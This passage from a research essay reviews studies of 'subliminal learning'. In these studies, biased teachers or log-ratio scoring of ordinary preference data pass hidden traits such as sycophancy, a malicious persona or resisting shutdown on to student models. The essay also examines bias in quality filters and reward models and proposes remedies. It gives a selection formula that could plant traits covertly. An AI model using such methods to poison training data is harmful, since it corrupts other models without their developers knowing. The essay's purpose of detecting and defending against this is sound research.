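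Transfer between different models was generally weak. Qwen, Llama and Gemma students mentioned owls in 10.4%, 6.8% and 29.3% of answers after training on sequences from their own model, but in only 0.8% to 2.1% after training on another model's sequences. In each case, the student itself had ranked the sequences. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar difference for students trained on a million sequences of numbers from a Qwen teacher biased toward cats. A Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few per cent.

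These experiments differ from Rho-1 in important ways. Liu and colleagues selected whole examples, not tokens, and a deliberately biased teacher wrote the examples. They also trained their students with LoRA, which trains a small adapter instead of the full model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the phenomenon to LoRA. However, a post on the LessWrong forum reports subliminal learning with adapters of every size tested. In a second setting, with ordinary text selected by a log ratio, the transfer grew with the size of the adapter.

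### Selecting from ordinary text

That second setting comes from Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. Instead of having a teacher write new text, they selected from existing preference data, which pairs a better and a worse response to the same prompt. A scoring model reads each response with and without a system prompt that describes the trait:

score = [ ln p(better | trait prompt) − ln p(better) ] − [ ln p(worse | trait prompt) − ln p(worse) ]

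The student then trains on the highest-scoring pairs without the trait prompt. When the prompt told the scoring model to answer in Spanish, the student began to answer in Spanish. The selected data was all in English, according to MIT lecture notes on the work (Syla and Li, 2026). The researchers removed examples directly related to the target trait. The method also transferred preferences for animals and a malicious persona, and it worked when the scoring model and the student came from different families.

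This again happens because small scores add up over many examples. Suppose that half of all examples favour a trait by 0.01 and the other half oppose it by the same amount. In a random sample of 10,000, the scores nearly cancel, and the total is typically around 1 in either direction. If a developer selects 10,000 examples that all favour the trait, the total is 100. A person reading them one at a time would notice nothing, because each example is only very slightly more likely under the trait prompt.

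In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used the same selection method on a public preference dataset and produced students that were sycophantic or misaligned. These effects also carried over to other student models. A developer would worry more about sycophancy than about a love of owls, since a sycophantic model agrees with users when it has grounds to disagree.

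Aden-Ali and colleagues expect the method to work less well on fine-tuning data, which is less varied and already pulls the model towards some other behaviour. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) applied it to an ordinary fine-tuning corpus, choosing about 150 examples for each of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or writing as if in the nineteenth century. A model with 1.7 billion parameters showed four of the eight behaviours significantly more often after training on the examples chosen for each. They caution that such effects are often modest and don't always recur when they train on the same data again.

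These results resemble the use of a reference model more than the number-sequence results do, because selection alone introduced the trait. But the researchers chose each trait deliberately and searched for the data that most favoured it, whereas a reference model trained on good mathematics would have milder and more mixed leanings. The closest evidence for single tokens concerns a weakness rather than a value. When Pang and colleagues used a reference model that was poor at multilingual questions, the model they trained also did worse on them.

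### Whose writing quality filters favour

Developers have long used models of "good" text to filter web pages, and researchers have examined which writers these filters favour. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, a classifier trained to tell books, Wikipedia and popular web articles from a random sample of the web. When trained on equal amounts of both kinds of text, as here, such a classifier estimates the logarithm of the ratio between a text's probability in the first collection and its probability in the web sample. Its score is therefore related to those of Moore and Lewis and of Rho-1.

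Researchers applied the filter to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers and used a regression to separate the effects of different factors. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food. Using a first- or second-person pronoun lowered the score by 5 points. "I think" and "I'm not sure" contain such pronouns, so the filter may also give lower scores to some hedged writing, but the researchers didn't test this.

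Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas also scored higher, but each effect was modest. Scores were one point higher where local home values were double, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher. All the school and area characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, though the small differences add up between a rich city district and a poor rural one.

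The filter didn't favour accuracy. It gave indistinguishable scores to news articles from reliable and unreliable outlets. For English-language exam essays, the question a student answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' mark did. A reference model trained on polished text may likewise reward style and subject matter but not truth.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. One filter measures perplexity under a small language model trained on Wikipedia, much as Rho-1 measures reference loss. Across 50 topics, this filter's average scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with those of a program for detecting English. Such programs gave low scores to English pages full of product names, so the perplexity filter probably does the same.

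Filters that use no reference model can also treat writers unequally. A set of fixed rules about length, repetition and symbols removed 47% of pages from websites about women's fashion and 19% from websites about law. The same rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. Both studies measured which text passes the filters, so they support the first half of the predicted mechanism, that the choice of reference text favours some writers. They did not test the second half, that a language model trained on the filtered text takes on the bias.

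### Values inherited from a base model

A reference model's biases come partly from its curated text and partly from its earlier pretraining. Christian and colleagues studied how reward models, which score responses during reinforcement learning, inherit biases in a similar way. Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model on human preferences, so its scores should reflect those preferences regardless of which language model they started from.

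The researchers examined ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The same difference appeared in the language models that the reward models were built from, even before instruction tuning.

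To rule out differences in training data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both families on identical preferences. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed it. In a further test, even 100,000 pairs didn't close the gap between Qwen-based models and the other two families. Two publicly available reward models, trained with a different method on more than 630,000 pairs, still differed greatly.

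The comparison with reference models is only an analogy, since a reward model scores whole responses during reinforcement learning, while a reference model is used to select among tokens that people have already written. But training a reference model on a curated collection may similarly leave many of the base model's values in place. If the reference and training models share a base model, these values appear in both terms of the excess loss and largely cancel, leaving mostly the effect of the curated text.

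### Possible remedies

Using a reference model from another family removes this cancellation. Christian and colleagues computed a weighted log ratio between a small Llama model and a small Gemma model for the "greatest thing ever" question. Among more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting symbol. If a developer trained the Gemma model with the Llama model as its reference, selecting tokens by excess loss would tend to keep "Freedom" and drop "Love" in such contexts, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the text.

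A reference model from a different family may not be much safer when the data is ordinary language, even though number sequences transfer weakly between families. Ye and colleagues made 6,575 small datasets with unexpected side effects, nearly all by methods other than log-ratio selection, and 72% of them had the same effect on five other models from the Llama and Qwen families. The share was 53% among the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict from the text.

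A developer could also average the scores of several reference models. Suppose three references give "perhaps" probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, and the training model gives it 0.20. The average excess loss is −0.42, compared with −1.39 using only the reference that gives 0.05, so "perhaps" is more likely to be kept if the cutoff is lenient. Averaging helps only where the references disagree. Gururangan and colleagues point out that developers rely on the same few sources of "good" text, so references trained on those sources would share many biases. The developer also has to run each additional reference on the whole corpus.

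Self-scoring methods such as ssToken, which compares the current model with an earlier copy of itself, avoid outside influence but can reinforce the model's own errors. If early training raises the probability of a wrong answer from 0.10 to 0.20 and that of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.12, their retrospective scores are 0.69 and 0.18, so the next round of selection favours the wrong answer. The jump from 1.7% to 96.1% in Liu and colleagues' experiment shows how strong such feedback can be, although the researchers supplied the trait prompt that drove it in that case.

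Another option is to look for the bias before training, though reading the selected text doesn't work well. Ye and colleagues asked 21 machine-learning researchers to choose which of eight behaviours a dataset would cause. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time.

Hu and colleagues instead search for the system prompt that best explains a dataset. They first optimise a string of artificial token representations to lower the model's loss on the data, then ask the model to put that string into words. On number sequences from teacher models that each loved a particular animal, 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. When applied to selected preference data, the method also recovered prompts describing the trait. A developer could try it on the tokens that a reference model keeps, though milder biases would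 probably be harder to recover.

Training can include a penalty on movement towards a particular trait, but this only protects against traits the developer already knows to measure. Liu and colleagues' version reduced misaligned answers in Qwen from 29.5% to 6.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task.

### One corpus, two references

A direct test would be to train two models on the same corpus, each with a different reference model, where the reference models differ in a single trait. Hedging is a suitable trait because the log-ratio account makes a clear prediction about it. TOSS also used two reference models, but it combined them into one score instead of comparing models trained with each.

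1. Prepare two versions of a curated collection. One keeps words such as "perhaps" and "probably", and the other removes them wherever the sentence still makes sense.
2. Train a reference model on each version, starting from the same base model with the same settings, and check that the two are equally good at mathematics and general knowledge.
3. Train new models on one unedited corpus with Rho-1's rule, using each reference in turn. Keep the order of the text, the share of tokens and all other settings the same, and repeat each run several times.
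4. Add one group of models trained on all tokens and another trained on a random selection of the same size.

The first measurement would be the share of hedges that each reference keeps, and the second would be how often the trained models hedge on new text where human writers did. In the example at the start of this section, a reference that gives "perhaps" its true frequency of 20% leaves the model at 20%, while the confident reference lowers it to about 7%. In practice, the difference would probably be smaller. It should grow as selection keeps fewer tokens and disappear when selection keeps every token.

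A model can hedge less and still be honest, so the researchers would also need to measure abstention and calibration. They should repeat these tests after giving all the models the same fine-tuning, which narrowed the gap in mathematics between Rho-1 and ordinary training. The reference model's bias matters little to users if the difference in hedging disappears after fine-tuning. If the difference remains, developers would have to examine a reference model's tone and values as carefully as its test scores.
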